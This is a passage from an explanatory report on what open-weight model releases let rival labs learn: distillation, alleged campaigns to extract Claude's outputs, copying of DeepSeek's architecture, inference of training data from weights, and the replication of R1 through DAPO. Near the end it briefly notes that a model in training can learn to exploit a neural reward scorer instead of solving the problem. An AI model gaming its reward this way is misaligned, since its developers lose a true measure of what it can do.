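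The company also reports a 50- to 100-fold saving over reinforcement learning. The team first trained a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the original base model. The figure has little bearing on a rival lab, because a lab with the teacher's weights could simply use the teacher. In the same setting, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME after practising on a single maths problem, with 5,120 graded attempts. This suggests that grading can let a lab collect fewer questions, at least when teacher and student start as the same model.

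### What a lab gets from weights that it can't buy

A lab that pays for access to a model usually gets text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. On-policy distillation needs the probability that the teacher model gives to each token of text the student model wrote. A seller can decline to offer these probabilities, but anyone who runs the teacher can compute them. Thinking Machines Lab points out that any open-weight model with instruction training can therefore serve as a grader.

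Grading token by token is easiest when both models split text into the same tokens. In Alibaba's and Thinking Machines' experiments, the teacher and student both came from the Qwen3 family. A lab whose model has a different tokenizer must align the two sets of tokens or go back to learning from text. The reported savings may therefore overstate how much a typical rival would save by learning from another developer's model.

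A lab with paid access to a model can also use it for some grading. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against a list of criteria and used the scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. A score for a whole answer carries less information than a grade for every token, but it is still feedback on the student's own text.

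The price of the text is a minor consideration, because few labs that train large models would give up on distillation over it. A set of 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens comes to 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, it would cost $60,000, about a quarter of Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for the chips needed to run a model of R1's size. A lab that already owns suitable chips would save most of that by running the teacher itself, and would save more if it generated many extra answers and kept only the best.

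Access to the model's reasoning may be worth more. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and models trained on its outputs learned from both the reasoning and the answers. Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. A lab that has the weights can see everything the model writes, and may be able to recover some of the examples used in post-training.

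Weights also give a rival lab privacy. If it runs the teacher on its own machines, it doesn't have to send its questions to a seller, who could read them and learn what the lab is working on. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax collecting Claude's answers before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that it checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans.

A seller can also close an account or withdraw the model. By June 2026 Thinking Machines had removed both Qwen models in its experiment from its paid service, though anyone who had downloaded them could keep using them. Some open licences restrict training on a model's outputs, but the developer can't refuse requests to a downloaded copy. Anthropic, by contrast, says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation.

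### Distillation without weights

The disputes of 2026 concern models whose weights were never published. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also called distillation a widely used, legitimate method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a years-old debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

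OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, but Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, doubted that it had much of a case even if the claim were true, according to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025). DeepSeek hadn't responded at that point. Guo and colleagues address part of the accusation, saying that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not intentionally add synthetic data generated by OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. Their statement doesn't settle what DeepSeek used later in training, but it shows that a lab can learn a little from a rival's model without its weights or an account, because users post the model's answers online.

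It is hard to say how much the alleged campaigns helped. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It attributes the campaigns to the three labs with high confidence, based on technical records it holds, but knowing who sent the requests doesn't show how much a finished model gained from them. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples in the R1 set. They could have helped with particular skills, but they can hardly explain DeepSeek's progress as a whole. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax are about 16 times the R1 set, so a large contribution is much more plausible in its case.

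After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable in developing K3, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful at the time. The day before Kratsios's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions, saying American officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Unless officials publish what they found, outsiders can't tell whether such traces came from deliberate distillation or from American models' answers on the web.

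Moonshot had not publicly responded to the White House's accusation by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). China's government had rejected earlier accusations of this kind and credited domestic research, investment and international cooperation. Hamit also reports that some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together.

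The objection works against the strongest version of the charge, because Moonshot could not have pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion weights on Fable's answers in so short a time. It is weaker against the claim that Fable helped, since a lab can add distilled examples late in training and switch quickly to a new teacher model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

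If Anthropic's account is right, the three labs went to considerable trouble to learn from a closed model even though they could have downloaded many open ones, including each other's. They evidently thought Claude's better answers mattered more than the full probabilities, privacy and permanent access that come with weights. If so, an open release would be attractive to learn from mainly when it is close to the best closed models, or ahead of them at some task.

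Publishing a model's weights can also pass on what its developer learned from a closed model. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor may have received a little of what the model learned from Claude along with the weights. Anthropic didn't specify in its accusation which Kimi models were trained on the answers, so this is only a possibility.

### Open teachers at American labs

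Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen and other open models as teachers to train its own model. DeepSeek had already used Meta's Llama models as students, and now Meta was also benefiting from a Chinese lab's models. On a smaller scale, Thinking Machines used a Qwen model as both teacher and student.

Meta could easily have paid for text from a stronger closed model. But a large American company that broke the seller's terms by training a competing model on that text would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its account. Using an open model under a permissive licence carries much less of that risk. A lab that keeps to the terms may therefore be able to learn from a particular model only if its developer releases it openly, while a lab willing to ignore the terms can learn from closed models too.

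Meta did not necessarily depend on Alibaba. Without Qwen, it could have relied more on the other open models or on larger models of its own, and outsiders can't easily judge how much any of the teachers contributed. A lab can also use several teachers at once. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten teachers, each trained separately for a particular field. Such a student can end up better overall than any one of its teachers, and without one of them it would have lost only part of what it learned.

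## What do the weights reveal about how a model was designed and trained?

Cursor built on Kimi and Meta learned from Qwen without needing to know why those models were designed as they were. A lab that pretrains its own model must itself decide how many layers to use, how attention should work, which data to collect and how high to set the learning rate. The first two choices are fully visible in a released model, because nobody could run it without knowing them. The model reveals far less about the data and the learning rate.

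### What a model needs in order to run

Weights are stored in named tables, and running the model requires information about what each table is for and the order in which to use them. Developers therefore publish the weights with code and a configuration file that lists the types and sizes of the layers. They also have to supply the tokenizer, which assigns each token a number. The model was trained with that numbering, so it would produce nonsense with another tokenizer.

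The settings below come from the configuration file for a compressed copy of DeepSeek's R1, which has the same architecture as V3. The American software company Red Hat made the copy and added a block of settings for the compression. The file is on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| num_hidden_layers | 61 | layers |
| hidden_size | 7,168 | numbers that represent each token between layers |
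| vocab_size | 129,280 | tokens in the vocabulary |
| first_k_dense_replace | 3 | layers at the start that have no experts |
| n_routed_experts | 256 | experts per layer that the router can choose from |
| num_experts_per_tok | 8 | experts the router picks for each token |
| n_shared_experts | 1 | experts per layer that process every token |
| moe_intermediate_size | 2,048 | width of each expert |
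| num_attention_heads | 128 | attention calculations that run side by side in a layer |
| kv_lora_rank | 512 | numbers to which attention compresses each token |

Anyone can work out the model's size from this file. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million weights in all. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts hold 656 billion weights. Attention, the first three layers and the vocabulary add about 15 billion, which brings the total to the 671 billion that DeepSeek reports. A rival can estimate in the same way how much memory and compute a similar model would need.

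The file doesn't include the learning rate, the batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) or a list of data sources, because the model doesn't need them to run. It also doesn't include the reasons for design choices, so a reader can see that DeepSeek used 128 attention heads but not whether it tried 64.

The file does include a few settings left over from training, such as the spread of the random starting weights (0.02) and the strength of a penalty for using experts unevenly (0.001). Software that only runs the model ignores them, so a wrong value would do no harm and might go unnoticed. The file also lists an original text length of 4,096 tokens and a stretching factor of 40, which multiply to a maximum of 163,840 tokens. A reader could infer that DeepSeek first trained on short texts and lengthened them later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two lengthening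 stages, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. The file shows neither stage, and its maximum is longer than the reported training length.

### Did 01.AI build on Llama?

In February 2024, *The New York Times* reported that China's AI industry depended on American technology. Its main example was Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese startup 01.AI. The article said some of the technology in 01.AI's system "came from Llama", Meta's family of open models, and that the startup had built on it by training with new data. EleutherAI, a research group that has released its own open models, replied that the reporters had misread a discussion on Hugging Face.

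In that discussion, in November 2023, a user asked 01.AI to rename two components of Yi-34B so that software written for Llama 2 would work with it. Such names have no effect on what a model does, but software written to use a layer called "layer_1" fails if the developer has named it "layer_one". Several news outlets took the request as a sign that 01.AI had deliberately hidden a connection to Llama 2. EleutherAI says that such requests are common and that it has had the same problem with many of its own releases.

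01.AI used Llama 2's architecture, but EleutherAI mainly argues that Meta didn't invent it. Llama 2 differs from the original 2017 transformer in four main ways, all of which other researchers had already published.

| Component | Purpose | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | a function inside the feed-forward blocks that slightly improves quality | Noam Shazeer of Google Brain, 2020 |
| Rotary embeddings | help the model keep track of how far apart tokens are | researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 |
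| Pre-norm | reorders the operations in a layer so that training is more reliable | several groups, including Chinese academics with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Grouped-query attention | lets attention heads share stored data, which makes the model cheaper to run | Google Research, 2023 |

EleutherAI adds that Meta withheld the more valuable parts. Meta disclosed almost nothing in its report about where the training text came from, and it didn't release the training code. 01.AI had to assemble its own English and Chinese dataset and build its own pretraining system. In its technical report, published two weeks after the article, 01.AI says a standard architecture is sufficient and the data deserves far more effort. The company had an obvious reason to say so then, but the claim fits what other labs report.

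EleutherAI argues convincingly about who invented what. But the newspaper's wording could also mean that 01.AI had continued training Meta's weights, as Cursor later did with Kimi's. A shared architecture is no evidence of that, because two labs can train the same design separately from different random starting weights. Comparing the weights would be a better test, because light further training leaves most of them close to their old values, whereas two separate runs produce unrelated values.

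But EleutherAI's argument leaves out that a lab could skip some of its own tests by copying Llama 2's design. By 2023 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, and Llama 2 showed that these four worked well together in a large model. EleutherAI itself credits Llama 2 with helping to make grouped-query attention standard, and says that so much software supported Llama that departing from its design had become a disadvantage. Meta's paper also described the architecture, so labs could have avoided most of the same testing without the weights. The weights mainly made the design popular enough for other people to write software for it.

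Copying a published design also means accepting its weaknesses. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an interviewer from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr told DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that most Chinese companies copied Llama's architecture, and asked why DeepSeek didn't. Liang answered that copying was reasonable for a company that wanted to release an application quickly. DeepSeek wanted to reach artificial general intelligence with limited computing power, so it needed better designs. He said Llama's structure was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running cost.

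Liang gave rough numbers only for a different comparison, between China's best work and the world's best. He thought Chinese labs needed twice the compute because of their model structures and training methods, then double that because they used data less efficiently. These are estimates from the head of a company that had released a rival design two months earlier. Still, if an old architecture does need twice the compute, a lab that copies it saves some months of research but uses the extra compute in every training run.

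### How DeepSeek's design spread

The Yi dispute concerned a design whose parts were already public. Much of DeepSeek's architecture was new, so it is a better test of how much a release can reveal. DeepSeek introduced latent attention with V2 in May 2024 and used it again in V3 that December.

When a model generates text, every attention head looks back at the earlier tokens. For each of them it uses a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Software stores the keys and values to avoid recalculating them for every new token, and in a long conversation they take up a great deal of memory. With latent attention, a layer compresses each token into one short list of numbers, c, and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

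c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

Here h is the layer's full representation of the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights. In V3, h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. The layer stores c plus 64 numbers that record the token's position, for a total of 576 numbers. Ordinary attention with 128 heads of 128 numbers each would store 128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768, about 57 times as many.

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design divides each layer into many small experts instead of a few large ones, and adds a shared expert that processes every token. The shared expert can learn what nearly all text requires, so the others can specialise.

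Liang said latent attention began as one young researcher's idea. When the interviewer asked whether other companies would soon copy it, he replied that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. He also said there are no secrets in technology, but replication takes time and money.

Moonshot copied V3's design for Kimi K2 in mid-2025 and said so openly. Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on K2, writes that the team first ran many experiments with other architectures, the best of which only matched V3's. K2 was already going to be larger than V3 and use a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). The team didn't want to add an untested architecture as well, so it used V3's design and changed four settings.

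The first change raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384, which improved the model's predictions without increasing the number of weights it used per token. K2 then took more resources to run, because each chip had to read about 2.5 gigabytes more expert weights while generating text. To compensate, Moonshot halved the number of attention heads to 64, which saved about 5 gigabytes per chip and greatly reduced the resources needed to process long texts. Moonshot's tests showed only a small loss of quality. The team also put experts in every layer but the first, whereas DeepSeek had left them out of the first three, and dropped a rule that made the router choose among groups of experts. Liu's memory figures are theoretical estimates for one type of chip.

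The published specifications support his account. Replicate's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, which reproduces Moonshot's description of the model, lists latent attention, 384 experts, 64 attention heads and one layer without experts. A configuration file on Hugging Face for the later Kimi K2.5 also lists 384 experts and 64 heads, with one expert group instead of DeepSeek's eight.

Zhipu's GLM-5, released in 2026, resembles V3 less closely. According to a table from its technical report, reproduced on the reference page *GLM-5*, the company's earlier GLM-4.5 had 96 attention heads that shared eight sets of keys and values (grouped-query attention). GLM-5 compresses keys and values to 512 numbers, as V3 does. NVIDIA's developer guide, *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)*, calls this "DeepSeek-style" latent attention.

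| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 78 |
| Numbers per token between layers | 7,168 | 7,168 | 6,144 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 384 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 |

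GLM-5 also uses sparse attention, a newer DeepSeek method that ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* traces to DeepSeek's V3.2. A small component scores the earlier tokens, and the model then applies full attention only to the most relevant ones. GLM-5 selects 2,048 of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.1*. That is about 1% of a 200,000-token text. Zhipu kept this architecture, and the published files of *GLM 5.3*, updated in September 2026, still list the same model type.

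The evidence is weaker for the French company Mistral. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes the model as a "granular" mixture of experts with 675 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion per token. V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. A fine-grained mixture of experts of almost the same size looks like DeepSeek's influence, but similar totals don't prove a shared design, and Mistral's description doesn't mention DeepSeek or latent attention.

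Not every lab copied DeepSeek. ByteByteGo notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4, both released after V3, use grouped-query attention, which is simpler to build.

### Did the weights or the papers carry the design?

This chain of borrowing probably depended less on published weights than ByteByteGo, an engineering newsletter, suggests. ByteByteGo credits both the weights and detailed technical reports. But DeepSeek's report on V3 contains the equations for both latent attention and the expert layers, so a competent team could build them without downloading the model. Liu cites the report and a DeepSeek talk as sources for how to spread K2's experts over many chips. The V2 paper also describes a training setup, which can't be read from V2's weights, and Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, applied it to his own models, according to the introduction to Liang's interview.

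The files contain some details that the equations lack. In V3, the shares of the eight chosen experts add up to one, and the model then multiplies their combined output by 2.5, a factor set in the configuration file. The equations for the expert layer in DeepSeek's report omit this factor, so a lab that worked only from them would leave it out. GLM-5's configuration has the same factor and the same abbreviation for the routing method, "noaux_tc". As the Yi dispute showed, developers may reuse a name just to keep a model compatible with existing software. The matching factor is better evidence that Zhipu consulted DeepSeek's files or code, although its engineers could have arrived at 2.5 themselves.

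A lab can also use the weights to check its own code. It can load DeepSeek's weights into its own attention code, run the same text through that and DeepSeek's version, and see whether the results match. This could save days or weeks of searching for a bug that makes training slightly worse without stopping it. A released model's design is also a safer choice because other people can test the model. Liu gives V3's proven performance at scale as one reason for adopting its architecture. Paid access and a good paper would have provided some of that assurance, but less.

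The release gave Moonshot a design at least as good as any its own architecture experiments produced, though the team still ran those experiments. The paper alone would probably have given it nearly the same benefit.

According to the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 but no paper, training code or information on the data. A rival can still read the model's architecture from the published files, but it won't learn which alternatives Mistral rejected.

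### Can a rival recover the training data?

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, and researchers have had most success using them to infer how a model was fine-tuned. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, assume that a developer has published both a base model and a fine-tuned version. A rival can then subtract one set of weights from the other to see how fine-tuning changed the model, and search public text for examples that would have changed the base model in the same way.

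Every training example pushes each weight a little up or down. The size and direction of these pushes come from the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The method, called SELECT, looks for a set of examples whose combined push points in the direction

θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base),

where θ stands for all the weights. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning moved them by (4, 3). Texts A and B are near-duplicates, and each would push the weights by (3, 0). Text C would push them by (0, 3). A simple way to score each text is to multiply its pushes by the changes and add the results, which gives 12 for A and B and 9 for C. Yet A and B together push by (6, 0) and miss the second weight entirely, while A and C push by (3, 3), which is much closer to the right direction. SELECT therefore adds examples one at a time and takes account of those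 it has already chosen.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. They then set the true data aside, had the fine-tuned model label 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, and used SELECT to pick 1,000 of them. Finally, they trained a new copy of the base model on this selection and compared its accuracy with that of models trained on randomly chosen passages or on the true data.

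| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of subject) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

On AG News, choosing the passages with the highest individual scores gave 48%, worse than choosing at random, which confirms that near-duplicates are a problem. The IMDB result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would be right about half the time.

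The team also tried SELECT on Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion weights, fine-tuned on ordinary web text. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the larger model, random data gave a perplexity of 3.31, data chosen by SELECT gave 2.30, and the true data gave 2.01. For the smaller model, SELECT's data gave 2.61, barely better than the 2.63 from picking the texts that were easiest to predict. The selected texts were hardly more similar to the true data than random ones were, so in this experiment SELECT found useful substitutes rather than the original data.

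SELECT does better when the true examples make up a larger share of the pool of public text. So it might help a rival work out which public datasets a developer used. It wouldn't uncover a private collection of expert answers, which is probably what the rival would most want.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two sets of weights to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. It blends the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions to create 15 intermediate models, then measures how strongly sample texts of each kind would push each model toward the fine-tuned version. Kinds of text that made up more of the training data should push harder. A small neural network, trained on examples with known mixtures, turns these measurements into estimated shares.

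| Method | Average error for BERT | Average error for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Test whether individual texts were in the training data | 6.3 points | 14.1 points |
| WARP | 4.6 points | 10.4 points |

The errors are in percentage points per category. With four categories, the average share is 25%, so an error of 10 points leaves a lot of uncertainty. WARP also requires knowing the categories in advance and having samples from the same source as the training data. The categories in the experiments were clear-cut, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. BERT and GPT-2 small are tiny by current standards, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on models that went through several long stages of training.

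Many developers publish the two sets of weights that these methods need. DeepSeek released V3's base model and R1, and Moonshot and Mistral have released base and instruction-trained versions of Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3. But R1's further training was mostly reinforcement learning, and neither research team tested its method on that kind of training.

A rival can also get a chat model to generate conversations like those in its training data. In training, developers mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu and colleagues gave a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Since the model had learned to continue text in this format, it wrote a plausible user request. They then had it answer the request, and repeated the process to build a large instruction dataset. This works best with weights, because whoever runs a model controls its entire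 input, whereas a paid chat service normally inserts the markers itself. The output is new text in the style of the training data, though some of it may closely copy real examples, and a rival can't tell which.

### Why pretraining data is harder to recover

Fine-tuning starts from a base model that the developer may have published, in which case its weights can be subtracted from those of the fine-tuned model. Developers rarely publish the random weights that pretraining starts from, so the same subtraction is usually impossible for pretraining. Pretraining data is also harder to recover because there is so much of it. Morris and colleagues note that a fine-tuning set may take up less than a gigabyte while the weights of a very large model take up two thousand, so such a model has ample room to memorise the set. V3 was pretrained on 22 tokens per weight, too many for it to have memorised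 them all.

The tokenizer gives some evidence about the training data mixture. Most tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly join the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, so the order of the joins shows which pairs were most frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) used this order to estimate the proportions of different languages and of code in that text.

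Suppose the pair "th" makes up 3% of neighbouring characters in English and 0.5% in code, while two spaces in a row make up 0.5% in English and 8% in code (all four figures are invented). If a tokenizer joined the two spaces before "th", the share of code, s, must satisfy

0.5(1 − s) + 8s > 3(1 − s) + 0.5s,

which means that s is more than 25%. Every further join adds another condition of this kind, and thousands of them together can narrow the range considerably.

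The estimate applies to the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the pretraining data. Labs also reuse tokenizers. Olmo 3's derives from one of OpenAI's, so its early joins would reflect OpenAI's text more than the Allen Institute's. A developer can also publish a tokenizer without the model's weights, as OpenAI has done, so this method doesn't always require an open-weight release.

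Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, do use the weights. They study how models recall facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some kinds of fact, one simple formula can turn the model's internal representation of any musician into its representation of the right instrument:

instrument ≈ W × musician + b

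The formula works well when the paired names appeared together often enough in pretraining, on average about 1,000 times for a model with 7 billion weights and about 4,000 times for a smaller model of the same family. Merullo and colleagues therefore used how well the formula worked to estimate how often a name had appeared. Their method carried over to a model trained on a different dataset. A rival could use it to learn, for example, that a developer's data contained a lot about music. But the estimates are approximate and don't show which websites the text came from or how the developer filtered it.

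None of these methods recovers the learning rate or the batch size. Morris and colleagues assume that the rival already knows which optimizer the developer used and how many steps the training took. The released weights reveal even less about failed experiments, because developers run most of them on other models, whose weights they don't release.

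## How much of the training recipe does a technical report give away?

A model's files can contain incorrect training settings. The configuration file for R1, which shares V3's design, lists 0.02 as the standard deviation of the random starting weights and 0.001 as the strength of the penalty for using experts unevenly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 0.006 and 0.0001. A lab that wants to train a similar model should therefore take its settings from the report.

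### What the reports disclose

DeepSeek gives V3's full learning-rate schedule. The rate rose from zero to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens. It then fell to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion, and the model trained on the last 500 billion at low constant rates. The amount of text per step grew fivefold early in the run, to about 63 million tokens.

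Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes nearly the same schedule as V3's. The learning rate stays at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 10 trillion tokens, then falls to a tenth of that over the remaining 5.5 trillion, with 67 million tokens per step. Moonshot had taken V3's architecture, so it probably started from V3's schedule too, which V3's weights wouldn't have revealed. However, two labs could easily choose such round numbers independently.

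DeepSeek is much vaguer about V3's data. It reports 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse" tokens, with more languages and a larger share of maths and programming than in V2, but doesn't list the sources or give proportions. It does precisely explain one technique, which moved a passage from the middle to the end in a tenth of the documents so that the model learned to fill gaps as well as continue text. A rival could copy that quickly, but it would still have to collect and clean its own trillions of tokens.

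A report can also spare a rival some experiments, if the rival trusts the results. DeepSeek trained eight test models to check two methods. One was multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one. In the larger test models, multi-token prediction raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 44.5 to 53.7, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.5 to 66.6. By the usual formula, training the eight models took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or 11% of the operations used to pretrain V3 itself.

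| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek R1 (later version) | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Total size and a general description | Number and kinds of questions, but not the questions | The data itself |
| Settings | Detailed for pretraining | Detailed for reinforcement learning | Complete, in the code and logs |
| Infrastructure | Long description | Description of each part of the system | Training code |
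| Rewards | Outline | Formulas and some of the judging prompts | Code |
| Failures and comparisons | Tests of selected methods | Some failed methods and exploited rewards | Tests of alternatives, plus logs |

The R1 column refers to a later, much longer version of the report. With the original release, DeepSeek disclosed its algorithm and type of reward but not its training data or configurations, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 maths questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions, as well as programming tasks, and explains some of the choices. For example, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software can't easily check them. It also avoided using a neural network to score reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit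 the scorer instead of solving the problem.

How soon a technical report appears matters as well as how much detail it gives. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it hadn't disclosed the training data or methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July and more details in a technical report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) says that Moonshot then published the weights and the report, along with parts of its infrastructure code, including software for communication between the model's experts and tools for running AI agents at scale. Rivals waited only a couple of weeks for K3's report, but about a year for the fuller account of R1.

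### From 30 points to 50

The best evidence of what R1's original report left out comes from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model with reinforcement learning alone and reached 47 points on AIME 2024. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team applied the published algorithm to the same base model and reached only 30.

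The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in a 2024 paper on maths. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer i earns a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

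The team found several problems and fixed them one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO without changes | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions with all-right or all-wrong answers | 50 |

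The length limit caused trouble because the software cut off long answers and treated them as failures, even when the reasoning was sound. A gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

GRPO also limits how far training on one batch of answers can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. The model's likely choices therefore become even more likely, and after a while its 16 answers are nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28 times the old value.

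In the original formula, every answer counts equally, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token answer. Weighting all tokens equally made training more stable but added only one point. The largest gain came from discarding questions that the model always or never solved and drawing new ones until the batch was full. The gains depend on the order in which the changes were made, so replacing those questions might have added less on its own.

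The final method, DAPO, beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Half the steps doesn't mean half the computing, because the software also generates answers that it discards, though the team says this barely affected total training time.

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives a setting that may explain part of the original gap. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek let a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value, so a token at 1% could reach 11%. *DeepSeek-R1* says this limit is crucial, and that setting it low makes the model worse while setting it high can make training unstable. A team using the usual limit of 1.2 times could not have learned this from the published formula. But DeepSeek gives the number for R1, not for its Qwen experiment, and the ByteDance team's much smaller increase in the limit added only two points.

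The two teams also used different data. Yu and colleagues at ByteDance trained on 17,000 maths problems, while DeepSeek's data also covered programming and science, so the ByteDance run was better tailored to a maths test. Yu and colleagues also rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, which made checking more reliable. For a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version gave the form k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19. Differences in data or other settings may therefore account for some of the 17 points that the first attempt lacked, and the final lead of three points, about one AIME problem, doesn't prove that DAPO is the better algorithm.

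Still, an outside team turned an incomplete report into a working method in about two months. It needed Qwen's weights to do this, but not R1's. Even without R1's report, the team would have had some help, because GRPO was already public and Moonshot published a paper on a similar approach, Kimi k1.5, in the same month as R1.

### A hundred days of replication

Other teams soon matched DeepSeek's result too. Zhang and colleagues list five efforts that started from the same Qwen base model.

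| Model | Algorithm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's experiment | GRPO | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | PPO | 48.1 |
| VC-PPO | modified PPO | 48.8 |
| DAPO | modified GRPO | 50.0 |
| SRPO | modified GRPO | 50.0 |
| VAPO | modified PPO | 60.4 |

PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well an answer is going. The Chinese company StepFun used it for Open-Reasoner-Zero and rewarded only correct answers, whereas DeepSeek also rewarded the right format. So a lab could reach DeepSeek's score without GRPO. DeepSeek's own tests also suggest this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO does considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly as well with it at 1.0.

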